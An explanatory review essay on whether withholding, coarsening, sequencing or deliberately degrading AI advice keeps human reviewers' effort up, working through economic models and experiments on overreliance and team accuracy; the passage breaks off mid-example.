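# Sequencing, withholding and degrading AI advice to keep human reviewers engaged

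## Why reviewers stop checking AI advice that is usually right

Many organisations let an AI system assess a case and leave the final decision to a person. A radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked, or a loan officer sees a default score before opening the file. The reviewer is the person who makes or approves the final decision, and the AI advice is the AI's answer, score or recommendation. Sometimes the law requires human oversight, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that such oversight might achieve: taking over when the AI fails, catching its individual errors, or, most ambitiously, forming a team that outperforms either the person or the AI alone.

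To catch an AI's errors, reviewers have to put effort into examining the case themselves. When the advice is usually right, they have little reason to do this, and they tend to put in less effort once they can rely on the advice. Economists call this "effort crowd-out." Some designers propose restoring that effort by giving up some of the AI's speed or accuracy. They would make the reviewer answer first, withhold the advice on some cases, make it less precise, deliberately make it worse, or plant known errors among the real cases. The question is whether such measures lead to better final decisions than either full disclosure, where the reviewer sees the AI's whole assessment on every case, or automation, where the AI decides without human judgment.

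### What a check is worth to a fact-checker

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) recruited people online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each screen showed a statement, a link to a Google search and the probability that the statement was true, as estimated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 95% of the statements given a 95% probability were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct verdict, and accuracy also improved their odds in a $20 lottery. In the first stage, they took 46.8 seconds per verdict on average.

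A participant who simply accepts statements with a score of 95% earns the 35 cents on 95 out of 100 of them. A flawless checker would earn it on the other five as well, so each check is worth at most 1.75 cents, leaving the lottery aside. At 46.8 seconds a check, that comes to about $1.35 an hour. At a score of 99%, it comes to 27 cents an hour. Participants responded to the lower value of checking by spending about 40% less time on statements with a score of 100% than on statements with a score of 50%.

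In general, if the AI errs with probability p and a reviewer who checks its advice catches an error with probability q, checking raises accuracy by only p times q. This gain shrinks as the AI improves and p falls. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that when pay depends only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as p approaches zero.

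### The acceptance rule

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, turn the reviewer's choice into a simple rule, building on a model from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* The reviewer sees the advice together with its probability of being right, P(AI). They can accept it, or they can set it aside and solve the case themselves, which succeeds with probability P(human). A correct final answer brings a reward g and a wrong one a penalty b. Solving costs effort c, however the case turns out. The expected payoffs are:

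- Accept: P(AI) × g − (1 − P(AI)) × b
- Solve: P(human) × g − (1 − P(human)) × b − c

Accepting pays at least as well when the first line is no smaller than the second. Collecting terms and dividing by g + b gives the rule:

**Accept if P(AI) ≥ P(human) − c/(g + b)**

With g = b = 10 and c = 1, the last term is 1/20, or 5 percentage points, so the reviewer defers to the AI even when they are up to 5 points more accurate than it is. If the reviewer would be right 90% of the time and the AI is right 86% of the time, accepting yields 8.6 − 1.4 = 7.2 and solving yields 9 − 1 − 1 = 7. The reviewer does better by accepting, although the decision is then four points less likely to be right. The reviewer knows both probabilities exactly, so this result doesn't depend on bias or misplaced trust.

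The size of the discount depends on the effort a case takes and on the stakes. A case that takes four units of effort raises it to 20 points, while increasing the penalty from 10 to 190 cuts it to half a point. But b is only the reviewer's penalty, which may be a small fraction of what a misdiagnosed patient or a rejected borrower loses. If that penalty reflected the full harm, deferring would be a sensible way to save work, and there would be little reason to discourage it. The case for interfering is therefore strongest when the reviewer bears all of the effort and little of the harm.

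The rule also assumes that the reviewer believes the AI's stated confidence and that solving a case means ignoring the advice. A real reviewer can often read the advice and look for the flaw, which takes less effort. Still, some evidence suggests that people weigh effort and reward in roughly the way the rule describes. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 people, and most of the studies involved finding the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. How often people followed wrong advice varied with the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the AI's explanation and the money at stake. This supports the direction of the rule, though not any particular number of points. The fact-checkers, however, relied on the AI less than they should have when its score was below 33% or above 69%,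 where they would have done better by just following it.

### What designers can change

The proposed measures differ in which part of the arrangement they alter.

| What changes | Measure | What the fact-checker would see |
|---|---|---|
| When advice appears | Cognitive forcing: answer first, wait, or ask for the advice | The AI's score, but only after entering a verdict |
| Which cases carry advice | Selective advice | A score on some statements and none on others |
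| How detailed the advice is | Coarsening | "Likely true" in place of 81% |
| How accurate the advice is | Degrading | A score from a weaker model, or one with added noise |
| What else is mixed in | Planted errors | A few statements with scores that the designer knows to be wrong |

Any of these methods might improve decisions by getting reviewers to do more work, or by getting them to give the advice its proper weight once they have done that work. Better decisions alone don't show which of these happened, but the two effects can be distinguished in the fact-checking data.

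Participants made less effort when they saw the AI's score. In the second stage of the experiment, they consulted outside sources on 63.0% of statements with the score and 69.4% without it, and spent 44.6 seconds per statement rather than 48.3. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that, using only their own information, participants would have reached the right verdict just 0.1 percentage points less often as a result, which is indistinguishable from zero. The loss was larger, 2.7 points, on statements that the AI rated as probably false. These estimates assume that time, clicks and self-reported use of sources capture all the effort that matters.

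The bigger problem was how participants weighted the evidence. They put too much faith in what they had found out for themselves, and 29% of the statements they declared definitely false were true. Correcting that overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their neglect of the AI's score. Getting these participants to make more effort would therefore have addressed the smaller problem. Professionals may differ, since Agarwal and colleagues note that radiologists in earlier work had a fair view of their own ability but gave too little weight to the AI.

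### Two kinds of error, four yardsticks

A reviewer can err by accepting wrong AI advice (overreliance) or by rejecting correct advice (underreliance). Team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, depends on both. Much of the interest in sequencing, withholding and degrading advice comes from their effect on overreliance alone, which can be very misleading.

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 85 right. Under full disclosure, the reviewer accepts 80 of the 85 right answers and 12 of the 15 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one, so the team scores 80 + 3 = 83. A designer then adds some friction, which makes the reviewer more sceptical. The reviewer now accepts only 8 of the 15 wrong answers, so overreliance falls from 80% to 53%. But they also accept only 74 of the 85 right ones, so underreliance rises from 6% to 13%. The team now scores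 74 + 7 = 81, which is worse than before even though overreliance fell by a third.

As the AI gets more accurate, each increase in underreliance cancels more of the benefit of reducing overreliance. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, each extra point of underreliance cancels almost 6 points of reduced overreliance. At 95%, it cancels 19. Making the reviewer more suspicious of all advice is therefore unlikely to help when the AI is very accurate. The reviewer needs a better sense of *which* advice to suspect. This is why *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) warns against reading too much into team accuracy alone, because the same gain can come from accepting right advice more often or from telling right and wrong advice apart.

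Experiments bear this out. When Holstein and colleagues paid a flat bonus for solving cases independently, the share of advice that people accepted without trying the case themselves fell from 50.5% to 13.0%, yet accuracy slipped from 64.3% to 63.2%. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study from Google DeepMind, varied what an AI assistant showed to people who were checking AI-written sentences for factual errors. They focused on 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence:

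- With the AI's reasoning and verdicts on screen, reviewers were right on 84% to 86% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, against 71.3% without help. But they did significantly worse than unaided reviewers where the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly.
- With two opposing AI arguments, in the style of a debate, overreliance disappeared. So did the benefit.
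- With only search results and quoted evidence, reviewers rose to 79.3% where the AI was right and lost nothing where it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help).

The last result is about as good as one could hope for, but when the researchers went back to the same pool of reviewers, who were by then more practised, the evidence no longer made a significant difference.

Studies define overreliance differently, which makes their rates hard to compare. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied teams answering questions with AI help, counts overreliance only when people who had the right answer switch to the AI's wrong one. By that measure, one strong team relied on the AI too little and one weak team relied on it too much, so the same amount of friction is unlikely to have suited both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, reports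 that several common interventions have a neutral effect at best.

To judge a measure, then, one wants four numbers to hold it against. For the fact-checking experiment they were:

- Reviewer alone: 68.9% (second stage)
- AI alone: 73.3%
- Full disclosure: 72.3% (second stage)
- Best possible combination: 75.3% (both stages pooled)

Agarwal and colleagues calculated the last figure statistically from the participants' stated probabilities and the AI's scores. Full disclosure did better than the reviewer alone, but it took some human effort and scored about a point lower than the AI alone, or about the same once the first stage is also counted. Over both stages it scored 73.3%, so better weighting could have added only about 2 points here. More effort by reviewers could in principle raise the maximum achievable through weighting, since it would give them better information to combine with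 the AI's.

Reviewers who are much less accurate than the AI overall can still improve the result if they are given the right cases. In the DeepMind study, the AI alone scored 87.7% and individual reviewers scored 75.1%, but the best combination tested reached 91.3%. It used the AI's answer for sentences where the AI's confidence was high, and a majority vote of reviewers who saw the evidence for the rest.

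### Do teams beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams did better than humans alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, which covers most review work, teams fell short of the better of the two by 0.27.

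The average combines opposite results. Teams outperformed both the human and the AI when the human was the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but fell well short of the AI when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Two tasks in the meta-analysis show this contrast with the same set-up, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%). In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. In classifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI. This hypothesis can't be tested with the pooled data, but it fits the exchange rate above, since a reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad will mostly reject good advice.

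Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. The same three researchers have since built a version of their analysis that updates itself, using AI agents to find and screen studies and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all about generative AI and almost none of them in the earlier set. As before, human-AI teams beat humans alone, by 0.53, but trail whichever of the human or the AI does better alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The experiments also vary enormously, so neither average is much use for predicting what will happen in a particular workplace.

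There are exceptions. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court judgments against defendants who never responded, people with AI help generally outperformed both the AI alone and people working without it. They accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its wrong advice.

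As AI improves, human reviewers seem likely to compare less well with it at fact-checking. Agarwal and colleagues reran their calculations with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026, using web search. The AI alone scored 86.4%. They predict 83.0% for full disclosure and 86.7% for the best division of cases between the AI and reviewers who see its score. Both predictions assume that people would respond to a given score from the new model just as they did to the same score from the old one.

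## Models in which a less reliable AI raises human effort

People who work with an AI usually have some idea of how good it is and can adjust their effort accordingly. If a better AI makes them work less, the final decisions may get worse. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, present a formal model of this problem, in which an organisation can gain by choosing a less reliable AI than the best one available. Later models lead to similar conclusions in other ways. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion is fragile because it depends heavily on how well the human does without any AI.

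### A human and an AI search for the same answer

In the model, an organisation must choose one of several options, and at first nobody knows what any of them is worth. Hiring is one of Athey and colleagues' examples. One candidate is best for the organisation, worth B to it and βb to the hiring manager. Another is the manager's favourite, worth b to the manager and αB to the organisation. The numbers α and β are at most 1 and measure how closely the two sides' interests agree. Other candidates are so bad that leaving the post empty, which is worth 0 to everyone, is better than choosing blindly.

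The manager discovers what the candidates are worth with probability e, and the effort this takes costs g(e), which climbs more and more steeply. The AI discovers it with probability E, at no extra cost. Everyone knows E. Events then run in this order:

1. The organisation gives the final say to either the manager or the AI.
2. The manager chooses how much effort to make.
3. The side without the final say reports what it has found.
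4. The side with the final say picks a candidate, using the other's findings if it has none of its own.

An AI that finds nothing makes no recommendation, so in this basic version it never gives wrong advice. A "less reliable" AI makes recommendations less often.

Suppose the AI has the final say. The manager's work then matters only when the AI finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E, and in those cases a discovery is worth b. The manager keeps adding effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Economists call this the first-order condition:

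**AI has the final say: (1 − E) × b = g′(e)**

Here g′(e) is the cost of a little more effort. If the manager has the final say, a discovery always counts. But a manager who discovers nothing can still fall back on the AI's candidate, worth βb to them, whenever the AI has found one. Effort only brings in the difference:

**Manager has the final say: (1 − Eβ) × b = g′(e)**

When E rises, the left-hand side of both equations falls. Since g′ rises with effort, effort has to fall too. The manager works harder with the final say than without it, provided β is below 1, because they would rather have their own favourite than the AI's. If β equals 1, the two conditions are identical, so the manager's effort is the same with or without the final say.

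In a simple case, the AI has the final say, interests agree fully (α = β = 1), B and b both equal 1, and effort costs e²/2. Then g′(e) = e, so the manager's effort is 1 − E. The organisation gets 1 if either the AI or the manager finds the answer, so its expected payoff is E + (1 − E)². The last column of the table repeats the calculation with b = 0.8, which means the manager would succeed only 80% of the time without an AI.

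| AI's chance of finding the answer (E) | Payoff if the unaided manager always succeeds | Payoff if the unaided manager succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the middle column, every imperfect AI does harm. An AI that finds the answer half the time makes the manager halve their effort, and a quarter of the answers are missed. But slightly weakening a good AI makes the result worse. Lowering E from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the payoff from 0.91 to 0.84. To exceed 0.91, the organisation would have to cut E below 0.1, which is close to switching the AI off. In the last column, even switching off a good AI would lower the payoff, because any AI with E above 0.75 gives a higher payoff than having none.

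The manager is better off with each improvement in the AI. Their payoff net of effort is 0.5 with no AI, 0.625 at E = 0.5 and 0.905 at E = 0.9. An organisation that also subtracted its employees' effort from its own payoff would therefore welcome every improvement too. The incentive to hold the AI back arises when the organisation counts only the answers.

Proposition 1 of the paper gives two conditions, either of which guarantees that the organisation always prefers a higher E. One is that α is low enough. The manager's discoveries are then worth little to the organisation, so it loses little when they dry up. In the quadratic example, α of one half or less is enough. The other condition is that effort doesn't respond much to the AI's quality:

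**g′(e) / [g″(e) × (1 − e)] ≤ 1**

The term g″(e) is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises. When it is large, effort changes little as the AI improves. With quadratic costs, the fraction is e/(1 − e), which is above 1 whenever effort is above one half. This happens when E is below one half, the range where the payoffs in the middle column are falling.

### Unreliable and antagonistic AI

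Athey and colleagues sort AI systems into four types, by whether the human or the AI should make the final decision and whether the organisation gains from improving the AI. In two of the types, the organisation deliberately leaves the AI weaker than it could be. One is "unreliable" AI, which makes the final decision but is kept weak so that the human keeps looking for answers in case the AI finds none. This suits an organisation whose employees don't share its goals very closely but respond strongly to incentives.

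An "antagonistic" AI sometimes recommends an option that the human particularly dislikes. The human then works harder to avoid having to fall back on that option. This happens only when the human has the final say. Otherwise, they could not override the AI's choice however hard they worked, so they would have no reason to do more.

In the aligned example, with E = 0.5, the manager's effort is 0.5 and the organisation's payoff is 0.75. Suppose the organisation changes the AI so that half of its recommendations are for a candidate worth 0.8 to the organisation but only 0.2 to the manager. The AI's average recommendation is now worth 0.6 to the manager, whose effort rises to 0.7. The organisation's payoff rises to 0.835, even though the advice is worse for both of them. But with E = 0.9, the same change lowers the payoff slightly, from 0.91 to 0.90, because the extra effort no longer makes up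 for the worse recommendations.

Extra effort does not always serve the organisation either. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), Athey gave the example of managers who like to hire people who look like them. An unbiased AI would antagonise these managers into reading every application, but only to build a case for the candidate they already preferred. The managers would work harder, but the owner who wanted less biased hiring would not get it. Letting the AI overrule the managers would solve that problem but leave them unmotivated.

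### Expected advice lowers effort in advance

The manager chooses how hard to work before seeing anything from the AI, knowing only how likely it is to find the answer. The drop in effort therefore comes entirely from expecting a recommendation rather than being swayed by one.

This is a problem for one of the most popular measures, making reviewers answer before they see the advice. Suppose a reviewer enters a verdict, sees the AI's answer, and can then change the verdict before it becomes final. If only the final decision counts, the reviewer is in much the same situation as the manager. With E = 0.9, the reward for finding the answer oneself is a tenth of what it would be without the AI, and effort is 0.1 instead of 1. The reviewer can meet the requirement to answer first by typing in a guess. Answering first therefore doesn't by itself restore the effort of someone who expects good AI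 advice to follow, though it may still help in another way, because advice that hasn't appeared yet can't bias how someone reads the evidence.

For that to happen, the first answer has to matter. The organisation could score or pay for it, or it could leave the reviewer unsure whether any advice will follow. But if the AI's answer follows in only a random half of the cases, an AI with E = 0.9 is worth no more than one with E = 0.45. The manager's effort rises from 0.1 to 0.55, while the organisation's payoff falls from 0.91 to 0.75.

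The manager would benefit most from seeing the AI's report before starting work, because they could then save all their effort for the cases the AI had left open. In the aligned example with b = 1, they would solve all of those cases, and the organisation's payoff would be 1 whatever the value of E. This works because the model's AI gives no answer when it can't find the right one. A real AI often gives a wrong answer that looks just like a right one, so seeing the answer first doesn't tell the reviewer which cases to check.

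Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, found that timing matters in the same way when people produce work with an AI's help. In a simple version of their model, a completed task is worth 1 to the worker, the effort of doing it by hand subtracts 0.2, and the AI either does the whole task or fails completely. The worker must choose how much effort to make knowing only that the AI succeeds with probability q. Working by hand yields 0.8 for certain and leaving the task to the AI yields q on average, so the worker does it by hand as long as q is no higher than 0.8. Just above that point, the worker leaves the task to the AI, and the share of completed tasks drops from 100% to about 80%.

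Aouad and colleagues also studied an AI that becomes more capable when it works but fails just as often as before. This improvement can lower output too, unless the worker can judge the AI's output perfectly before deciding how much work to do. A more capable AI can reduce output on tasks where the returns to extra work shrink at an accelerating rate, but it always raises output where they shrink at a slowing rate.

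### When the advice comes before the effort

Dell’Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, puts the advice first. A recruiter has to accept or reject a candidate, who is good with probability p. The AI gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1, and a number a describes how precise the scores are. At a = 1 they are pure noise. As a grows, good candidates' scores pile up near 1 and bad candidates' near 0. (The densities are a·s^(a−1) for good candidates and a·(1−s)^(a−1) for bad ones.) The recruiter uses Bayes' rule to turn the score into a probability that the candidate is good:

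**P(good | s) = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]**

The recruiter can then act on that probability or learn the truth at a fixed cost C, between 0 and ½. If a correct decision is worth 1, investigating yields 1 − C, so it is worth doing only when the probability lies between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, the recruiter is already sure enough to decide without investigating.

Suppose C is 0.1 and good and bad candidates are equally common. Without an AI, guessing yields 0.5 and investigating yields 0.9, so the recruiter investigates everyone and is always right. With an AI that moves the probability that a candidate is good to either 0.05 or 0.95 every time, following the AI yields 0.95. This is more than the 0.9 from investigating, so the recruiter stops investigating. Accuracy falls from 100% to 95%, while the recruiter's payoff net of effort rises from 0.90 to 0.95.

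Dell'Acqua's main theorem is that accuracy is U-shaped in a. With a useless AI the recruiter checks everything, and with a perfect one there is nothing to check. In between, some errors get through. The theorem doesn't say how many, but with C = 0.1 and even odds the share of wrong decisions works out at (1 + 9^(1/(a−1)))^(−a). For a few levels of precision, that gives:

- At a = 2, the AI alone is right 75% of the time and the recruiter using it 99.0%.
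- At a = 3, the AI alone is right 87.5% of the time and the recruiter 98.4%.
- At a = 5, the AI alone is right 96.9% of the time and the recruiter 99.3%.

Accuracy at the bottom of the U is still about 98.4%. The loss is slight because the scores vary between candidates and the recruiter still investigates the doubtful ones, who make up 41% of the total at a = 3. Accuracy fell further in the earlier example because the AI was equally confident about everyone. Even so, accuracy in this model cannot fall below 1 − C, because the recruiter never accepts a risk of error greater than C.

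Making this recruiter decide whether to investigate before seeing the AI's score, with no chance to reopen the case later, could reduce accuracy. At a = 4, investigating yields 0.9 and waiting for the AI yields 0.9375, so the recruiter investigates nobody and is right 93.75% of the time, the same as the AI alone. Had they seen the scores first, they would have investigated the doubtful candidates and been right 98.9% of the time. With the weaker AI at a = 3, the same rule raises accuracy, because the recruiter investigates everybody and makes no mistakes.

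Dell'Acqua also proves that "algorithm aversion", the belief that an AI is less accurate than it is, can only improve decisions. Someone who thinks a recommendation has an 85% chance of being correct, when the chance is 95%, will investigate and find the truth. As Dell'Acqua points out, this depends on investigation always succeeding. The model also leaves out overconfident people who override a more accurate AI, as many of the fact-checkers did. Dell'Acqua then tested the model's central prediction in an experiment with 181 professional recruiters.

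### Sharing the blame and outdoing the AI

People may also rely on an AI for reasons other than saving effort. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) models a person who already has an opinion, formed without effort, and sees the AI's answer before deciding. They want to be right, but they also care how they compare with the AI. Being wrong alongside the AI is less bad for them than being wrong alone, because some of the blame falls on the AI. Being right when the AI is wrong may bring extra credit.

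Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question is "no" 60% of the time, and a human's own opinion is right 80% of the time. The human gains 1 point for a right decision and loses 1 point for a wrong one if the AI was also wrong, or 3 points if the AI was right. If the AI's accuracy is between 60% and 75%, the human does best by saying "yes" only when both opinions are "yes". With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the human's decisions are then right 81% of the time, which is more often than either opinion alone.

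If the AI becomes slightly more accurate than that, the human does best by copying it every time, and accuracy drops from 81% to 75%. The human defers to an AI less accurate than they are, purely to avoid being wrong alone. The AI would have to improve to 81% to make up the loss.

The opposite can happen when the human has a stronger wish to outdo the AI. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, being right alone is worth 3, and being wrong alone is no worse than being wrong together. Once the human's own accuracy passes 75%, they ignore the AI and team accuracy again falls from 81% to 75%, so a less accurate human would make the team more accurate.

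In the first example, weakening the AI from 76% to 74% would bring team accuracy back up to about 81%. Lagziel and Tsodikovich instead recommend adjusting liability and rewards, which can remove the sudden drop without degrading the AI. If the human is penalized equally for being wrong alone and being wrong together with the AI, and gets no extra reward for being right alone, the human simply tries to be right. In their model, degrading the AI makes sense only for a designer who can't change liability or rewards.

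### How much depends on the assumptions

In Dell'Acqua's model and in the quadratic example, a human working without an AI never fails, so an imperfect AI can only reduce accuracy. The general model of Athey and colleagues rules out such perfect performance by assuming that the last bit of certainty takes infinite effort.

If Dell'Acqua's recruiter is instead right 90% of the time after investigating, and investigating still costs 0.1, they will investigate only when the AI's confidence is below 80%. An AI that is 85% sure of every case then lowers accuracy from 90% to 85%, while one that is 95% sure raises it to 95%. The AI does harm only between 80% and 90%, where it is worse than the human but not by enough to justify the effort. This range comes from the discount in the acceptance rule. When investigation never fails, the range runs from 90% to 100%, so improving an AI beyond 90% doesn't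 end the harm until the AI is perfect. Dell'Acqua accepts that if effort didn't guarantee the right answer, the curve would be J-shaped, with a perfect AI producing higher accuracy than no AI.

The value of effort also depends on whether the human can find out something the AI doesn't know. If a recruiter is right 90% of the time and the AI 95%, and the recruiter is never more than 90% sure of an opinion, investigating is a waste of time because the recruiter should defer to the AI whenever they disagree.

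Phoning a former employer is different. Suppose a call settles the matter for certain 60% of the time, reveals nothing otherwise, and costs 0.1. If the AI is right with probability x, the call raises accuracy by 0.6 × (1 − x), so the recruiter will make it as long as x is below about 83%. That gives:

- No AI: the recruiter calls, and is right 80% of the time.
- An AI that is right 82% of the time: the recruiter calls, and is right 92.8% of the time.
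- An AI that is right 90% of the time: the recruiter doesn't call, and is right 90% of the time.
- An AI that is right 95% of the time: the recruiter doesn't call, and is right 95% of the time.

Replacing the 90% AI with the 82% one would improve decisions, but replacing the 95% AI with it would make them worse. This seems to be a fairer picture of when degrading could work than either of the original examples. The AI has to be accurate enough that people stop checking, but no more accurate than those people would be with a weaker AI. The designer also has to know whether degrading a particular AI would help, which depends on the cost of a phone call.

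All of this assumes that the designer can't pay for the effort. In the model of Athey and colleagues, the human's reward b is fixed. To keep effort at one half in the quadratic example, b would have to be 1 when E is 0.5, 5 when E is 0.9 and 50 when E is 0.99. Yin and colleagues proved that any pay based only on accuracy has the same runaway cost, but they also show that bonuses for catching planted errors avoid it.

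Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which a firm can pay people to be vigilant, but this is so expensive that the firm may prefer to use a less reliable AI or do without the human. They also found that firms benefit when an AI is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know where to check. In the model in *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026), AI reduces the effort needed for passable work more than the effort needed for careful work. Firms then have to pay more to get careful work, and some settle for less of it.

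The models can't show how strongly effort responds to better advice, so that has to be measured. Agarwal and colleagues compared their fact-checking results with the predictions of Athey and colleagues and of Dell'Acqua. They found that the drop in effort was too small to justify hiding any of the AI's assessment from participants. It worked better to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident.

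### When the AI is nearly perfect

If the AI succeeds 99% of the time in Athey and colleagues' quadratic example, the human makes almost no effort and the organisation's payoff is 0.9901, hardly more than the AI would achieve by itself. A weaker AI could beat that only if the human would find the answer more than 99% of the time without help. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation with a perfect AI should use it and give it the final say.

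In the example from Lagziel and Tsodikovich, the human copies an AI that is right 99% of the time and so is equally accurate. Weakening the AI until the human starts thinking again would lower accuracy to about 81%. In the simple model of Aouad and colleagues, the worker would complete every task if the AI's success rate fell to 80%, but only because doing the task by hand never fails.

Dell'Acqua's recruiter accepts the AI's advice and is right 99% of the time. To get the recruiter investigating again by degrading the AI, the designer would have to make it wrong more than 10% of the time. Accuracy would then rise to 100%, but the recruiter would spend 0.1 in effort on every case to change the outcome of one in a hundred. That is 10 in effort for each error avoided, when a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. If the designer counts that effort as a loss, degrading the AI makes sense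 only where a correct decision is worth more than ten times as much to the organisation as to the recruiter. Such an organisation could also raise the recruiter's own stake more than tenfold, and the recruiter would then check even the AI that is right 99% of the time.

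## When advice shown before an inquiry worsens the decision

In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter could either learn nothing more or spend a fixed amount of effort to learn the whole truth. Most reviewers can also skim a file, or look into one question and ignore another. Economists describe this choice with models of "rational inattention", in which people decide how much to learn, and about what, by weighing the value of knowing more against the effort of finding out. In the versions discussed here, the reviewer reads the AI advice first, makes whatever further inquiries seem worthwhile, and then decides.

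The reviewers in these models have no biases and trust the AI exactly as much as they should. Showing them advice before the inquiry never makes their decisions worse on average when a case has only two possible outcomes, but it sometimes does when there are three.

### Paying for certainty

The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. For a yes-or-no question where the reviewer thinks "yes" has probability p, it is:

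**H(p) = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)**

This is 0.69 when p is 50%, 0.33 when p is 90%, and 0 when the reviewer is certain. An inquiry costs λ times the amount by which it reduces H on average. The reviewer can gather any kind of evidence, in any amount, at the same rate.

Gross utility is the value of the final decision, averaged over cases. Net utility is gross utility minus the effort the reviewer puts into the inquiry. The reviewer tries to maximise net utility, while a patient or a borrower cares only about gross utility. Advice that saves the reviewer a lot of work but makes decisions slightly worse raises net utility and lowers gross utility.

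### Why two possible answers are safe

*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) studies a reviewer who must judge whether a case is good or bad. The case is good only if two pieces of evidence are both positive. A machine reveals the first piece accurately and without any effort from the reviewer. If that piece is negative, the case is bad. If it is positive, the case is more likely to be good, but the reviewer still can't be sure.

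In this model, a reviewer who investigates always stops at the same level of confidence, e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1), which is 90% when λ is about 0.455. If p, the reviewer's initial probability that the case is good, is between 10% and 90%, they investigate until they are 90% sure either way. If p is outside that range, they don't investigate, because they are already surer than an inquiry would make them. Accuracy is therefore the largest of p, 1 − p and 90%.

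Advice can't push accuracy below that floor. If it moves a reviewer from 50% to 60% sure, they keep inquiring until they are 90% sure. If it moves them to 95%, they stop there and are right 95% of the time. Boyacı and colleagues extend the result to a machine that makes mistakes and to a reviewer who only partly trusts it.

Some kinds of error can become more common even when accuracy improves. Suppose that 30% of cases are good and that a positive result from the machine raises the probability that a case is good to 60%. Accuracy improves from 90% to 95%, and wrong rejections of good cases fall from 7.5% to 1.9% of cases. But wrong approvals of bad ones rise from 2.5% to 3.1%, which could matter a great deal if a wrong approval means unnecessary surgery.

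Advice can also prompt an inquiry that would not otherwise have happened. If only 5% of cases are good, a reviewer without advice rejects them all without investigating and is right 95% of the time. Suppose the machine rules out five-sixths of the cases and returns a positive result for the rest, which raises their probability of being good to 30%. The reviewer then investigates the positive cases, and overall accuracy rises to 98.3%. *Human and Machine* finds that this extra effort appears when people are most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking.

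### The general test

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) worked out when this reassuring result holds in *Does AI Help or Harm?*. Their analysis covers any number of possible states of the world, any set of actions, any payoffs, and other measures of uncertainty besides entropy.

G is the gross utility a reviewer ends up with after starting an inquiry from a given belief. Good advice raises the reviewer's belief in some cases and lowers it in others, but leaves the average unchanged. For example, if seeing a warning flag raises the reviewer's estimate of the chance of disease, seeing no flag must lower it. The effect of advice is therefore the average of G over the beliefs the advice might produce, minus G at the original belief.

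Chen and colleagues prove that no advice can lower gross utility, whatever the starting belief, if G is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If G isn't convex, there is always a starting belief and a two-message AI signal that together make decisions worse. In the 90% example, the graph of accuracy slopes down from 100% to 90%, runs flat, and slopes back up to 100%, so it is convex.

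They also prove that G is always convex when there are only two states. A belief is then a single number, and the reviewer has only one question to investigate. From any starting belief within a certain range, the investigation ends at one of the same two beliefs. Advice can change how often the reviewer ends at each, or move their belief beyond those two points, but it can't make them investigate a different question.

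### A flag that stops the doctor from looking

Advice shown before an inquiry can worsen the decision when there are three states. In Chen and colleagues' example, a doctor must decide whether to treat patients who fall into three groups. Severe patients gain 3 from treatment, low-risk patients gain 1, and contraindicated patients lose 3. Leaving a patient untreated is worth 0, and λ is 1.

Treating everyone would yield 0.3 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = −1.2 per patient, so a doctor who learns nothing treats nobody. Without an AI, however, some inquiries are worth making. The doctor then treats most of the severe patients, nearly half of the low-risk ones and very few of those whom treatment would harm. Gross utility is 0.364, and subtracting 0.244 for the inquiries leaves a net utility of 0.120.

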